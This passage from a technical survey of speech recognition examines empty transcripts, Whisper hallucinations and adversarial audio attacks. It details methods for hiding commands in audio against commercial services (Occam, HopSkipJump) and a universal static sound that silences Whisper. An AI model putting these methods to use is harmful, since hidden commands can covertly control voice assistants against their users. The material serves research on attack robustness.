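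A CTC recogniser with greedy decoding must return fragments or misspellings of "stop", such as "top", before its transcript goes blank, though perhaps only over a very narrow range of α. As α rises, the network's probabilities change smoothly, so the most likely symbol changes in one frame at a time, barring exact coincidences. A change in one frame can delete, replace or add a letter, but it can't delete all four letters of "stop". The region for "stop" therefore borders the regions for its fragments and misspellings instead of the gap. This argument fails if a language model swaps whole words, or if another stage rejects the whole recording or transcript. A service in which the gap really does surround each command probably has such a stage.

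Every mixture in the sweep would need to be rescaled to the same loudness. At the midpoint, each word is 6 dB quieter than in the original recording and the mixture as a whole is about 3 dB quieter, so without rescaling, an energy threshold could cause a blank reply whatever the words were. Repeating queries would show whether the service always returns the same transcript for the same audio, and shifting one word by a fraction of a second would show how much the timing matters.

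Even a perfect "Gap" result would cover only one straight line through the space of recordings. To show that the regions for two commands never touch, an experimenter would have to rule out every other route between them. Guo and colleagues later built an attack that uses such a route, through recordings that the system transcribes as text like "stopwhat" and "back what".

### Two people talking at once

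The blank reply may have another explanation. In its advice on preparing audio for its speech service, Google Cloud warns that several people talking at the same time "may be interpreted as background noise and ignored". If that happened here, the mixture failed because it contained two voices rather than because the commands differed. A control that mixed recordings of two people both saying "stop" would separate the explanations. Since the command would be unambiguous, a blank reply would point to the overlap.

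No study of overlapping speech has run the stop–backward sweep, but several show what recognisers return when voices overlap. Overlap causes errors. In one set of meeting recordings in *Who Spoke What When?* (2026), 32% of segments contained overlapping speech, and those segments accounted for about 90% of the errors.

The errors are mostly missing words. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) describes a controlled test of models based on Whisper. The experimenters removed the pause between pairs of utterances by two speakers and overlapped them by 0.2, 0.5 or 1 second. As the overlap grew, the larger model's error rate over both speakers rose from 27.8% to 46.2%, mainly because the model left speech out; it seldom added words that nobody had said. The models were trained on speech without overlap, which may be why they performed so badly.

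The largest recent comparison is by Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, who streamed the same audio to eleven current recognisers, some of them in more than one configuration. One test used 100 sentences from audiobooks, played in a room with several people talking in the background and recorded by a distant microphone. These are some of the results:

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Words missing | Clips with no transcript within 30 seconds |
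|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe | 38.7% | 24.3% | 0 |
| Whisper Large V3, self-hosted | 62.5% | 41.6% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, Smart mode | 71.2% | 45.4% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, default | 81.7% | 76.3% | 67 |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe (OpenAI) | 85.1% | 78.0% | 0 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 94.9% | 93.5% | 0 |

Google's Gemini returned no text in time for 67 of the 100 clips. On the other 33, its error rate was 40.3%, close to the best in the table, though those clips may have been easier. Smart mode, which tidies up the transcript, cut the number of blanks to 12. So the size of the gap can depend on a setting the customer chooses.

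It can also depend on how long the customer waits. Mansoor and colleagues traced one of the blank Gemini sessions and found that it returned "Add, and," 17 seconds after the audio ended. They didn't trace the others, so some of the 67 may have been late answers instead of refusals. The zeros in the last column should also be read cautiously. Deepgram left out 93.5% of the words, and a prompt but empty reply may not have counted as a missing transcript.

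These results suggest that the blank reply to "stop" and "backward" could come from the same error that all these recognisers make with overlapping speech, which is dropping words, rather than from a special response to inputs between two commands. A recogniser that drops three quarters of a long sentence still returns the rest, but if it drops a one-word command, it returns nothing.

Recognisers can also add words when speech overlaps. Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025), in *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, recorded group chats in which up to 100% of the speech overlapped, and recognisers that used only the sound had word error rates above 100%. Blank replies alone can't push the rate past 100%, so these systems must have written words that were wrong or that nobody had said. *Balancing ASR and diarization in end-to-end LLMs for multi-talker speech recognition* (2026) reports that a recogniser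 built on a large language model and trained on overlapping speech tended to fill the overlaps with repeated listener responses such as "yes", even after the developers had removed such words from the training transcripts. A mixture transcribed this way would fall outside the regions for either speaker's words and outside the region for blank replies.

A recogniser can also be trained to transcribe only one voice or both. *Lightweight Target-Speaker-Based Overlap Transcription for Practical Streaming ASR* (2025) reports on Czech television debates, where an ordinary recogniser had a word error rate of 68.0% on overlapping segments. Adding a second model, which receives a description of one speaker's voice and transcribes only that speaker, reduced the rate to 35.78%. *TellWhisper* (2026) presents a version of Whisper that labels who said what. On recordings with up to 30% overlap, its transcripts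 stayed coherent, usually with at most an occasional wrong word where the voices overlapped heavily.

*Sommelier* (2026) comes closest to a sweep with real recordings, varying both the relative loudness of two speakers and how much they overlapped. Separating the voices with software before transcription improved the results, especially for the secondary speaker. The paper reports error rates for each speaker, but not which mixtures produced blank transcripts.

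Some current models can understand both voices at the midpoint. *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks* (Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy, 2025) mixed pairs of three-minute stories at 0 dB, which corresponds to α = 0.5. Each model was told to attend to one speaker and then answered four-option multiple-choice questions about both stories. On the English stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 87.8% correctly for the speaker it was told to follow and 82.3% for the other, compared with 90.8% for a single voice. GPT-4o Audio scored 85.8% and 84.8%. Human listeners, for whom English was a second language, scored 72.5% and 60.4%. With three voices, Gemini scored 79.5% and 73.8%.

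These models were answering questions rather than transcribing, and a long story offers far more context than a single word. They also differ from the service that Guo and colleagues used. But the test shows that a mix of two equally loud voices is not inherently too ambiguous for software to extract both.

### One voice, halfway between two sounds

Testing whether ambiguity alone produces blank replies requires ambiguous recordings that contain only one voice. Phoneticians have made such recordings for decades by building a continuum, a series of sounds that changes from one syllable to a similar one in small steps. Unlike a mixture, which contains both syllables at once, a sound in the middle of the continuum is one voice saying something between the two.

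de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, made eleven-step continua from "lih" to "rih" and played them to wav2vec 2.0, the CTC recogniser from the previous section. At each step they read off the highest probability that the network gave to the letters L and R during the sound in question. The preference switched from L to R once, around the middle, which looks like the "Direct border" column. At some middle steps, though, both probabilities were low and a third symbol led. If that symbol was another letter, the result is closer to "Other words". If it was the CTC blank, the network would still have had the rest of the syllable to write, so the transcript need not have been empty.

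The border also moved with the preceding sound, as it does for human listeners. English words can start with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but hardly ever "sr". The network switched to R at step 4 after a "t", but only at step 6 after an "s".

*Ganong-like lexical effects and categorical bias in neural ASR*, a bachelor's thesis by Dawid (2026), applied a similar method to Whisper, using eleven steps between "d" and "t" in words such as "dash" and "task". The internal representation in Whisper's encoder changed from "d"-like to "t"-like more abruptly than in wav2vec 2.0, leaving a narrower band of sounds that the encoder treats as in between. Dawid measured only these representations, so the thesis doesn't show what Whisper would have written.

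When wav2vec 2.0 transcribes an odd word, it tends to choose a similar real one. In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024), it transcribed "wep" as "wept" and "plaing" as "playing" in some cases, although the speaker had meant "wet" and "plain". *MondegreensEval* tests five versions of Whisper on 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly the same but differ in meaning. It builds on the observation that the language model in Whisper's decoder can override unclear sound. Such a system could therefore return a plausible phrase where Guo and colleagues would expect silence. In an extreme case, Mansoor and colleagues gave ten clips without speech to Whisper-1, OpenAI's hosted version for complete recordings, and it produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching."

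None of the continuum studies reports blank replies near the middle of the continuum, which suggests that ambiguity alone is not enough to cause them. However, these studies change only one consonant at a time, whereas "stop" and "backward" differ in almost every sound. They also test networks on their own. A commercial service can add other stages before and after the network, and any of these could discard a recording that the network could have transcribed.

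## Where does an empty answer come from?

A recogniser can return nothing because an early stage discarded the sound, because the network and decoder produced no text, or because a later check deleted the text they produced. The caller often can't tell which happened. Google Cloud advises customers who get an empty response to check both their request settings and the audio. Guo and colleagues don't say which stage rejected their mixture of "stop" and "backward". Some services provide more detail. Microsoft, for example, has separate reason codes for audio that starts with only silence, audio that starts with only noise, and speech that the service detected but didn't recognise.

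### Speech detectors in front of the network

Many services run a speech detector (voice activity detection) before the recogniser. The simplest kind measures energy. Medallia's *Voice Activity Detection and utterance controls* describes a commercial engine that can add up signal energy over a time window, and that transcribes only the audio in which it detects speech. If the energy threshold is fixed, any recording falls into the resulting gap when someone turns it down far enough, whatever words it contains, because halving every sample cuts the energy to a quarter.

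Other detectors are neural networks that estimate whether a sound is speech. Silero VAD, a popular one, gives each frame of 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds, a probability of containing speech. The University of Amsterdam's *speech activity detection with Silero VAD* describes a version in which a speech segment starts when that probability rises above a threshold and lasts as long as it stays above a second, lower threshold, so a brief dip in the middle of a word doesn't end the segment.

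Customers can often adjust these thresholds. OpenAI's *Create transcription* page lists a detector setting between 0 and 1, and a higher value requires louder audio. IBM (2024) has one setting to stop music and coughing from being transcribed as words, and another that suppresses background audio, such as side conversations, according to its volume. AssemblyAI's *set minimum speech threshold* option lets the customer choose what share of a file must be speech. If a file falls below that share, the customer gets an error message and no text.

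A speech detector probably didn't cause the empty answer to the overlapping words "stop" and "backward", since overlapping words are still speech. Volume-based suppression is also a poor explanation if the words were equally loud, because neither would count as background.

### Blanks in every frame

In a CTC recogniser, ambiguity alone can produce an empty transcript. In a hypothetical frame where "stop" and "backward" overlap, the network might assign a probability of 0.3 to "s", 0.3 to "b" and 0.4 to the blank. The blank is then the most probable output, even though the two letters have a combined probability of 0.6. If only "stop" were present, "s" could have the whole 0.6 and would be the most probable output instead. When k letters share the remaining probability equally, the blank is the most probable output if its own probability is above 1/(k + 1), which is a half for one letter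 and a third for two.

A greedy decoder that meets two such frames in a row writes nothing. The full probabilities look different:

| Transcript | Alignments | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | εε | 0.16 |
| s | ss, sε, εs | 0.33 |
| b | bb, bε, εb | 0.33 |
| sb | sb | 0.09 |
| bs | bs | 0.09 |

Beam search would return "s" or "b", since each is twice as likely as the empty transcript. Splitting the probability between two words therefore produces empty transcripts mainly in greedy decoders.

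Even with greedy decoding, both words disappear completely only if the letters of one keep falling in the same frames as the letters of the other. In frames where "backward" has no letter, the letters of "stop" compete only with the blank, and some of them will probably appear in the output as a fragment.

### An end token at the start

With an attention decoder, the transcript is empty if the end-of-text token comes first. Suppose that this token has probability 0.4 at the first step, "stop" 0.3 and "back" 0.3. Greedy decoding returns an empty transcript, as with CTC, but this time beam search doesn't help. To return "stop", the decoder has to output that word and then the end-of-text token, so the transcript has a probability of at most 0.3, against 0.4 for the empty one. In CTC, the probability of "s" could be summed over three alignments, but here each sequence of tokens has only one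 path. A search that corrects for length may still return the longer text.

Whisper's larger models rarely stop at the first token without intervention. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran three of them on 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other sounds without speech. All three output some text for every clip, even if only a full stop. Zolkepli attributes this to the decoder's built-in language model, which produces fluent text even when the audio provides little evidence for it.

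### Thresholds after the network

Whisper's developers dealt with this by adding a check on the decoder's output. The decoder's vocabulary includes a special no-speech token, and the software reads off its probability. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, this probability alone was not enough to identify segments without speech. The developers therefore combined it with the average log-probability of the tokens in the transcript. The software treats a segment as silent if

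P(no speech) > 0.6 and average log-probability < −1.

An average of −1 means that the decoder gave its chosen tokens a typical probability of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Both conditions have to hold, so if the no-speech probability is 0.95 but the decoder writes "thank you for watching" with an average log-probability of −0.3, the invented words stay in the transcript. Across seven collections of long recordings, adding the check lowered the average word error rate from 10.6% to 10.2%.

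OpenAI's current documentation gives the same two-part rule but sets the no-speech threshold at 1.0. This is presumably a mistake for 0.6, since a probability can't exceed 1 and the rule as printed would never apply. Cloudflare, which runs Whisper for its customers, uses 0.6 and −1 as defaults and lets them change both. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, has neither setting. The same network can therefore have a sizeable gap at one company and almost none at another.

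A strict confidence threshold would produce the arrangement that Guo and colleagues describe. Suppose a service returns a transcript only if its probability is at least θ, and θ is greater than 0.5. If the regions of "stop" and "backward" touched, both transcripts would need a probability of about θ there, and the two would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. So as long as the probabilities change smoothly with the sound, there must be a gap between the regions of any two transcripts.

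If the threshold θ is below 0.5, the regions of two commands can touch. With θ at 0.4, for example, a mixture that gives each command a probability of 0.45 can lie on their border. Whisper's rule doesn't guarantee a gap either. It removes text only when the no-speech probability is high and the average log-probability per token is below −1. For a five-token transcript, an average of −1 means a total probability of only e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

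It is unclear whether Google's service had a strict confidence threshold in 2023, but low confidence would be a plausible reason for rejecting the mixture. A mixture of two one-word commands is short and has overlapping voices. Deepgram, another provider, lists both among the reasons for missing transcripts and explains that overlap can lower confidence.

Some empty replies may have nothing to do with where the recording lies relative to the decision regions. In a forum post, *Speech-to-Text*, a customer of Google's service describes sending the same short file several times with the same settings and getting a transcript only on the third or fourth attempt. This is one customer's account of one model, but if it is right, a single empty reply isn't enough to show that the recording lies in a gap between decision regions.

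### Systems that answer anyway

The gap between decision regions can be small, as it is in Whisper. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 files of noise, silence and everyday sounds, after removing those whose labels mentioned speech, singing or music. Whisper returned words or numbers for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these transcripts were "thank you", and another tenth were "thanks for watching". These phrases probably come from the video subtitles in Whisper's training data.

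The frequency of invented text also depends on the length of the clip. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, and Whisper's output contained invented text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths. An attacker who uses one-second commands would therefore often get words from Whisper where another service might return nothing.

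Published rates vary a lot, partly because researchers count differently. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) counts any transcript that isn't empty, while Barański and colleagues ignore transcripts that contain only punctuation. On Zolkepli's 42 clips of room tone, large-v3 scores 61.9% if only transcripts with words count and 100% if a full stop alone also counts. The rates also depend on which sounds are tested. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports 67.0% for Whisper small and 95.2% for large-v3 on a collection of city noises, but 79.2% for small and 63.1% for large-v3 on another collection of noises. A larger model therefore doesn't reliably have a larger gap.

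Invented text can also appear in transcripts of real speech, particularly around long pauses. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts. About 38% of those cases included potentially harmful or misleading statements.

Engineers can make a model return empty transcripts more often by training it on sounds whose correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli compared OpenAI's models with two versions that the company Mesolitica had trained further on Malay speech and on non-speech sounds. The last column gives the share of short phrases, spoken by synthetic voices in 83 languages, that each model transcribed correctly.

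| Model | Words on room tone | Words on music | Words on other non-speech | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malay version of turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

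The quietest model also returned nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. Zolkepli concludes that it learned a general reluctance to write rather than how to recognise silence. The table probably overstates the harm from that reluctance, because both Malay versions had become much worse at most other languages, which lowers the last column regardless of what they learned about silence.

Zolkepli's own training experiment is a fairer test. It used 33 pairs of models, all based on large-v3 and trained to return nothing for non-speech. One model in each pair was also trained on 22,845 clips in which a synthetic voice says phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate, such as "thank you for watching". With these clips, the model wrote fewer words on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and recovered more spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words on only 2.4% of the room-tone clips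 and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, up from 69.8% for the original large-v3. But the word error rate on clean English rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and the average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

This model still wrote words on 47.8% of the real recordings without speech, compared with 99.9% for the original. The drop looks larger than it would on ordinary recordings because Zolkepli collected clips on which large-v3 was already known to fail.

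An operator can also enlarge the gap without retraining anything. Barański and colleagues added noises before and after spoken sentences and put Silero VAD in front of Whisper. This reduced the share of files with detected inventions from about 21% to 0.2%, and the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%.

### When silence is the attacker's goal

Carlini and Wagner could silence any phrase in their tests with a perturbation below −45 dB, less than about a fifth of the average amplitude needed to produce a chosen phrase. Producing a chosen phrase took −38 dB against greedy decoding alone. That may be the fairer comparison, because they also used a frame-by-frame loss for silence, and it reduces the difference in amplitude to a factor of about two.

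Their basic attack already worked with the empty phrase as its target. They improved it slightly by also accepting a transcript made only of spaces. For each frame, the loss is

max( highest letter score − higher of the blank's and the space's scores , 0 ),

and the attack adds up this loss over all frames. (The paper prints this subtraction the wrong way round too.) The loss for a frame is zero as soon as either the blank or the space leads.

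An attacker who wants an empty transcript can leave many frames of ordinary speech alone, because a blank or a space is already the most likely symbol in them. In the other frames, the attacker has to suppress a letter but doesn't have to create a new one. This matters more than the number of alignments, which should make an empty transcript harder to reach than a short word. A strictly empty transcript has only one alignment, with a blank in every frame, whereas a short word has many. Counting transcripts that contain only spaces as empty removes some of this disadvantage.

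In an invented example, a frame has probabilities of 0.50 for "s", 0.40 for the blank and 0.01 for "k". The attacker has to close a gap of 0.10 to silence the frame, but 0.49 to turn it into "k". A chosen sentence also needs its letters in the right order, with blanks between any doubled ones, whereas silence can be any sequence of blanks and spaces. The effort still depends on the recording, since a frame with "s" at 0.99 would be much harder to silence.

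With an attention decoder, the attacker needs only one token to win, because the transcript ends there. To get a particular sentence, every token has to win in turn, followed by the end token. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, used this to build a universal attack, in which the same short sound silences any recording it precedes. If δ is the sound, xⱼ a training recording and ⊕ means "followed by", they looked for the δ that maximises

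P(end first | δ ⊕ x₁) × P(end first | δ ⊕ x₂) × … × P(end first | δ ⊕ x_J).

Raina and colleagues had white-box access and used gradients to adjust the sound, much as Carlini and Wagner did for single recordings. The sound lasts 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples), and its amplitude can't exceed 0.02 on a scale where the maximum is 1. In 16-bit audio that is about 655, roughly 24 dB below speech that peaks at 10,000. The sound is louder than Carlini and Wagner's silencing perturbation, but it ends before the speech begins, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the speaker will say. Raina and colleagues expect it to sound like static.

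Researchers made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and tested it on audiobook recordings that they hadn't used to create it. Depending on the model, the sound caused 97.8% to 99.7% of the recordings to produce an empty transcript. Without the attack, every recording produced a transcript, averaging about 18 words, and a random sound of the same length made no difference. The recordings that still produced a transcript under attack were mostly long ones. Their transcripts were shorter than before, and nearly all the changes were missing words rather than invented ones.

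Together with Zolkepli's results, this suggests that a gap can contain very few everyday sounds and still be close to ordinary speech. Room tone and music didn't make the large models return an empty transcript, but a calculated burst of static reliably did so in the smaller ones. The two experiments used different models, so nobody has yet shown both effects in the same network.

The sounds also silenced at least 92% of clips for every model on talks, broadcasts and short read sentences. They were less reliable when Whisper translated speech into English instead of transcribing it. For French, the success rate was 99.9% with the tiny model but 10.5% with the medium one. Raina and colleagues could train one sound to silence several Whisper models at once, but they don't expect it to work on a model left out of the training, because each model treats a different sound as its end-of-text token.

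## How do attackers search for a border they cannot see?

An attacker with decision-only access has no gradient to follow towards the target transcript, but can start from a recording that already produces it. Suppose the target is "open the door" and the original recording is a sentence from an audiobook. The attacker takes a recording of someone saying "open the door" and changes it little by little towards the audiobook sentence. The attacker keeps each change if the system still returns "open the door", and otherwise undoes it and tries another. A successful search ends with a recording that sounds much like the audiobook but lies just inside the region of "open the door". The Carlini–Wagner attack goes the other way, from the original recording to the target.

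The idea comes from image recognition. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which proposes random changes to an image, rejects those that lose the wanted label, and so follows the decision boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by working out which way the border faces. Their method repeats three moves:

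1. Search the straight line between the current image and the original for the point where the label changes.
2. At that point, try small random changes. Some keep the wanted label and others lose it, and the average difference between the two groups points into the target region.
3. Step in that direction, which makes room for another move towards the original.

The first move is a binary search, which tests the midpoint of the line, discards the half that can't contain the border it is tracking, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the border's position to about a thousandth of the line. The second move takes many queries because each one returns only a yes or a no. It also has to take place at the border, because small changes elsewhere usually leave the label as it was, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points out.

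### A landscape without slopes

Zheng and colleagues built a search of this kind, called Occam, for commercial speech services. It tries to minimise

L(x′) = D(x′, x) if C(x′) = t, and ∞ otherwise,

where x is the original recording, x′ the altered one, t the target transcript and D the distance between the two recordings.

The infinity means every failure counts the same. If the target is "open the door", then "open the floor", "good morning" and an empty transcript all score ∞, although the first has only one wrong word. With the CTC loss, an attacker could tell that "open the floor" was close and work out which samples to change next. Occam's objective is flat everywhere outside the target region. Inside the region, it slopes only towards the original recording, and following that slope far enough leads out of the region. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as a very small useful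 region in a large useless one.

The number of samples makes this worse. Suppose the current recording is at distance D from the original and the attacker takes a step of length r in a random direction. The new distance D′ satisfies

D′² = D² + r² − 2Dr cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the step and the direction of the original. In a space of n dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/√n in size, and it is negative half the time. For a recording with n = 100,000 samples, that is about 0.003. Even when the sign is right and the step has the best possible length, D/√n, the distance shrinks by only one part in 200,000. Halving it would take about 140,000 such lucky steps, and some of them would fail because they lose the target transcript.

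Testing the samples one by one takes no fewer queries. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues calculated in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) that estimating the full gradient once for a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries, one for each sample. That estimate also requires scores, which a decision-only attacker doesn't have.

### Searching in parts

Occam, an attack by Zheng and colleagues, starts from a text-to-speech recording of the target phrase. This recording is already in the target region if the service transcribes it correctly. A binary search then moves it to the border of that region.

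From there, Occam makes each new candidate by combining a deliberate move towards the original with some random noise. The move reduces the distance, and the noise varies the candidates so that some may get closer without losing the target transcript. If a candidate is farther from the original than the current recording, Occam can discard it without querying the system.

Occam also adjusts its noise during the search, using an evolution strategy called CMA-ES that records which changes have worked and makes similar ones more likely. The full version of CMA-ES tracks how every pair of audio samples varies together, which would take 10 billion numbers for 100,000 samples. Occam keeps only one number per sample, for how much that sample should vary.

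That problem is still too large to search well, so Occam sorts the samples into groups and changes one group at a time. Each query contains the complete recording, since the service has to transcribe all of it. If a change works, Occam keeps it and moves on to the next group.

The best way to group the samples isn't obvious, because they affect the transcript jointly. Neighbouring samples may belong to the same sound, but distant ones can also interact. Occam can therefore group them in four ways. One keeps the recording's order in time, one is random, and two sort the samples by how much the search currently varies them. Occam favours whichever method has recently brought the recording closest to the original, and it adjusts the number of groups in the same way. Zheng and colleagues found this necessary because the dependence between samples changes as natural speech turns into an adversarial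 example.

### A success rate that starts at 100%

Zheng and colleagues tested Occam on speech-to-text services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, using ten recordings per service and commands such as "call my wife". Every attack succeeded within the limit of 30,000 queries per example, or 10,000 on Google. The mean SNR was 14.37 dB for the speech-to-text services, and 14.23 dB for all the commercial services tested, including those that identify speakers.

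The 100% success rate is a poor measure of the search's quality, because a search that starts in the target region and never accepts a step out of it can't fail. An attacker who stopped after the first query would also have a 100% success rate, even though "call my wife" would be plainly audible in the recording. SNR is the better measure because it reflects how much of the command the search can remove. It ranged from 10.74 dB on Microsoft's service to 17.84 dB on Alibaba's. It also varies with the phrase. In a separate test on Alibaba's service, all 60 commands succeeded, but the SNR ranged from 9 dB for "turn off the window" to 38 dB for "what time is it".

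To find out what these figures mean for listeners, Zheng and colleagues played Occam's examples to 30 volunteers:

| SNR | Sounded normal | Heard talking | Recognised most of the command at first hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dB | 36% | 26% | 3% |
| 14 dB | 28% | 37% | 7% |
| 10 dB | 9% | 75% | 26% |
| 6 dB | 0% | 95% | 44% |

At Occam's average SNR, listeners reported hearing someone talking in more than a third of their judgements, though few could make out the command. They were probably hearing what was left of the synthetic speech that the search started from.

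### Attacks that see scores

Taori and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech without using its parameters. They used the probabilities it assigns to each character to compute the CTC loss for the target transcript. Their attack starts with a population of altered copies of the original recording. In each generation, it selects copies with a low loss, combines pairs of them and adds random high-frequency noise, which people hear less well. When progress stalls, it makes random changes more often. Once the transcript is within two edits of the target, the attack switches to estimating the gradient, using 100 randomly chosen samples at a time instead of all 80,000.

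The score-based attack was tested on 100 clips with random two-word targets. After 3,000 generations, 35% of the transcripts matched the target exactly, and the average transcript was 2.3 edits away. A score-based attack can make progress through such near misses, but Occam could not use a transcript that was two edits from the target.

Devil's Whisper, an attack from 2020, uses scores from commercial services to help train a surrogate model, which the attacker can then attack with gradients. According to Guo and colleagues, building the surrogate takes about 1,500 queries of 25 seconds each and covers only ten commands chosen in advance. When Zheng and colleagues reproduced the attack, it succeeded in 54% of cases. Three of the five services returned no scores, so Zheng and colleagues left out the steps that require scores when attacking those three. The missing scores can't explain all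 the failures, because Google's service did return scores and only half the attacks on it worked.

Zheng and colleagues compared these methods with Occam and other decision-only attacks. They started all the decision-only attacks from the same kind of point in the target region. The "evolutionary attack" uses CMA-ES without dividing the samples into groups.

| Attack | Success on DeepSpeech | Mean SNR | Success on five services | Mean SNR |
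|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occam | 100% | 12.7 dB | 100% | 14.4 dB |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 5.4 dB | 100% | 8.5 dB |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 3.2 dB | 100% | 6.3 dB |
| Evolutionary attack | 100% | 0.9 dB | 100% | 7.1 dB |
| Taori and colleagues (scores) | 10% | 18.7 dB | not tested | not tested |
| Devil's Whisper (scores where available) | not tested | not tested | 54% | 9.2 dB |

On the commercial services, Occam's perturbations had less than a fifth of the power of those from the evolutionary attack, which suggests that dividing the problem helps a great deal. The Taori attack started from the original recording and usually failed to reach the target transcript, but the few perturbations that succeeded were fainter than Occam's. Searches that start from audio with the target transcript always keep that transcript, but they may never get close to the original recording.

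Some newer attacks do not search the target system. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports an attack that computes its changes entirely on a surrogate, Whisper-small, and transfers to other recognisers better than earlier attacks. NI-Occam, a second attack by Zheng and colleagues, also sends no queries to its target.

### When an empty reply is still an answer

In a search that starts in the target region, the attacker only has to check whether the transcript is the target, and an empty transcript is enough to show that it isn't. Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker can't tell which way to go without feedback from the recogniser, but this isn't true of such a search.

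Take the mixture of "stop" and "backward" again, with α as the share of "backward". Suppose that the target is "backward", that the service returns it only when α is above 0.7, and that a gap lies below that point. A binary search between 0 and 1 would go like this:

| Query | α | Reply | Is it the target? | The border lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (empty) | no | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | backward | yes | 0.5 and 0.75 |
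| 3 | 0.625 | (empty) | no | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | (empty) | no | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | backward | yes | 0.6875 and 0.71875 |

The search would have taken the same steps if the three empty replies had been "stop" or "stop work". Occam begins with a binary search of this kind, and it also uses its later queries only to check whether the system still returns the target transcript.

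Occam's results fit this reasoning. Guo and colleagues found Google's service the most likely to return nothing, so it should have been a hard target if empty replies obstructed Occam. Yet Occam reached 15.33 dB there with 10,000 queries, compared with 10.74 dB on Microsoft's service and 11.22 dB on iFlytek's with 30,000. These results give no sign that the gap obstructed Occam, but the evidence is weak because there were only ten recordings per service and Google may have changed its system between the two studies.

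A gap can still make the final perturbation louder. If a service rejects every transcript below some level of confidence, the region of "backward" loses its outer parts. The attacker still knows which direction to search but has to stop farther from the original audio.

Random empty replies would disrupt the search more. One Google customer reported that the service sometimes returned nothing for a recording it usually transcribed. A single false "no" of this kind can send a binary search into the wrong half of the line. HopSkipJump relies on the same input always getting the same answer. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts that attack to classifiers whose answers vary.

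### Starting from noise

The gap becomes a serious obstacle when the attacker has no starting recording in the wanted region. *Back in Black* (2021) describes a version of HopSkipJump that adds random noise to an image until the label changes to the desired one, then starts the binary search. This is feasible when the list of labels is short. With a speech recogniser, random noise has practically no chance of producing "open the door", and it often produces no text at all.

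Guo and colleagues tried a noise-started search on two versions of DeepSpeech. They call it "brute force" and cite the Boundary Attack as its source. The attacks were untargeted, used ten commands and had to reach the same level of distortion. These are the average numbers of queries:

| Recogniser | White-box | Score-based | Guo and colleagues' own method | Started from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
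| DeepSpeech 1 | 90 | 206 | 185 | ∞ |
| DeepSpeech 2 | 75 | 197 | 226 | ∞ |

The infinity sign is the researchers' conclusion from a search that failed because the transcript stayed empty however the noise varied. Their own method avoids this by adding fragments of speech instead of noise alone.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the Boundary Attack on DeepSpeech, and it succeeded in every case. Their task was harder, because they needed a particular phrase and Guo and colleagues would have accepted any wrong words. The clearest difference is that Zheng and colleagues started from speech that DeepSpeech already transcribed as the target, while Guo and colleagues started from noise. The failure that Guo and colleagues report is therefore due to their starting point rather than to decision-only search in general.

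The result also depends on whether an empty transcript counts as a success. It does under Guo and colleagues' own definition of an untargeted attack, so the noisy recording was already a success and the search could have started reducing the noise. In practice, they must have required the transcript to contain words.

Biolková and Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, show that a search from random directions can work if any change counts. They attacked a transformer recogniser, using 100 audiobook sentences that it had transcribed correctly. For a direction θ, they looked for the distance to the border:

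g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which C(x + λθ/|θ|) ≠ C(x).

Attackers move outwards in equal steps along one direction until the transcript changes, then find the border with a binary search. Doing this for every direction would take too many queries, so they train a small neural network on the directions already tested to predict g(θ), the distance to the border in direction θ. They have full access to this network, so they can use its gradients to choose the next direction. With perturbations of up to a tenth of the maximum amplitude, about 100 queries were enough for a successful attack.

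An empty transcript would count as a success here, though Biolková and Nguyen don't report how many of their transcripts were empty. When they required more of the words to be wrong, fewer attacks succeeded.

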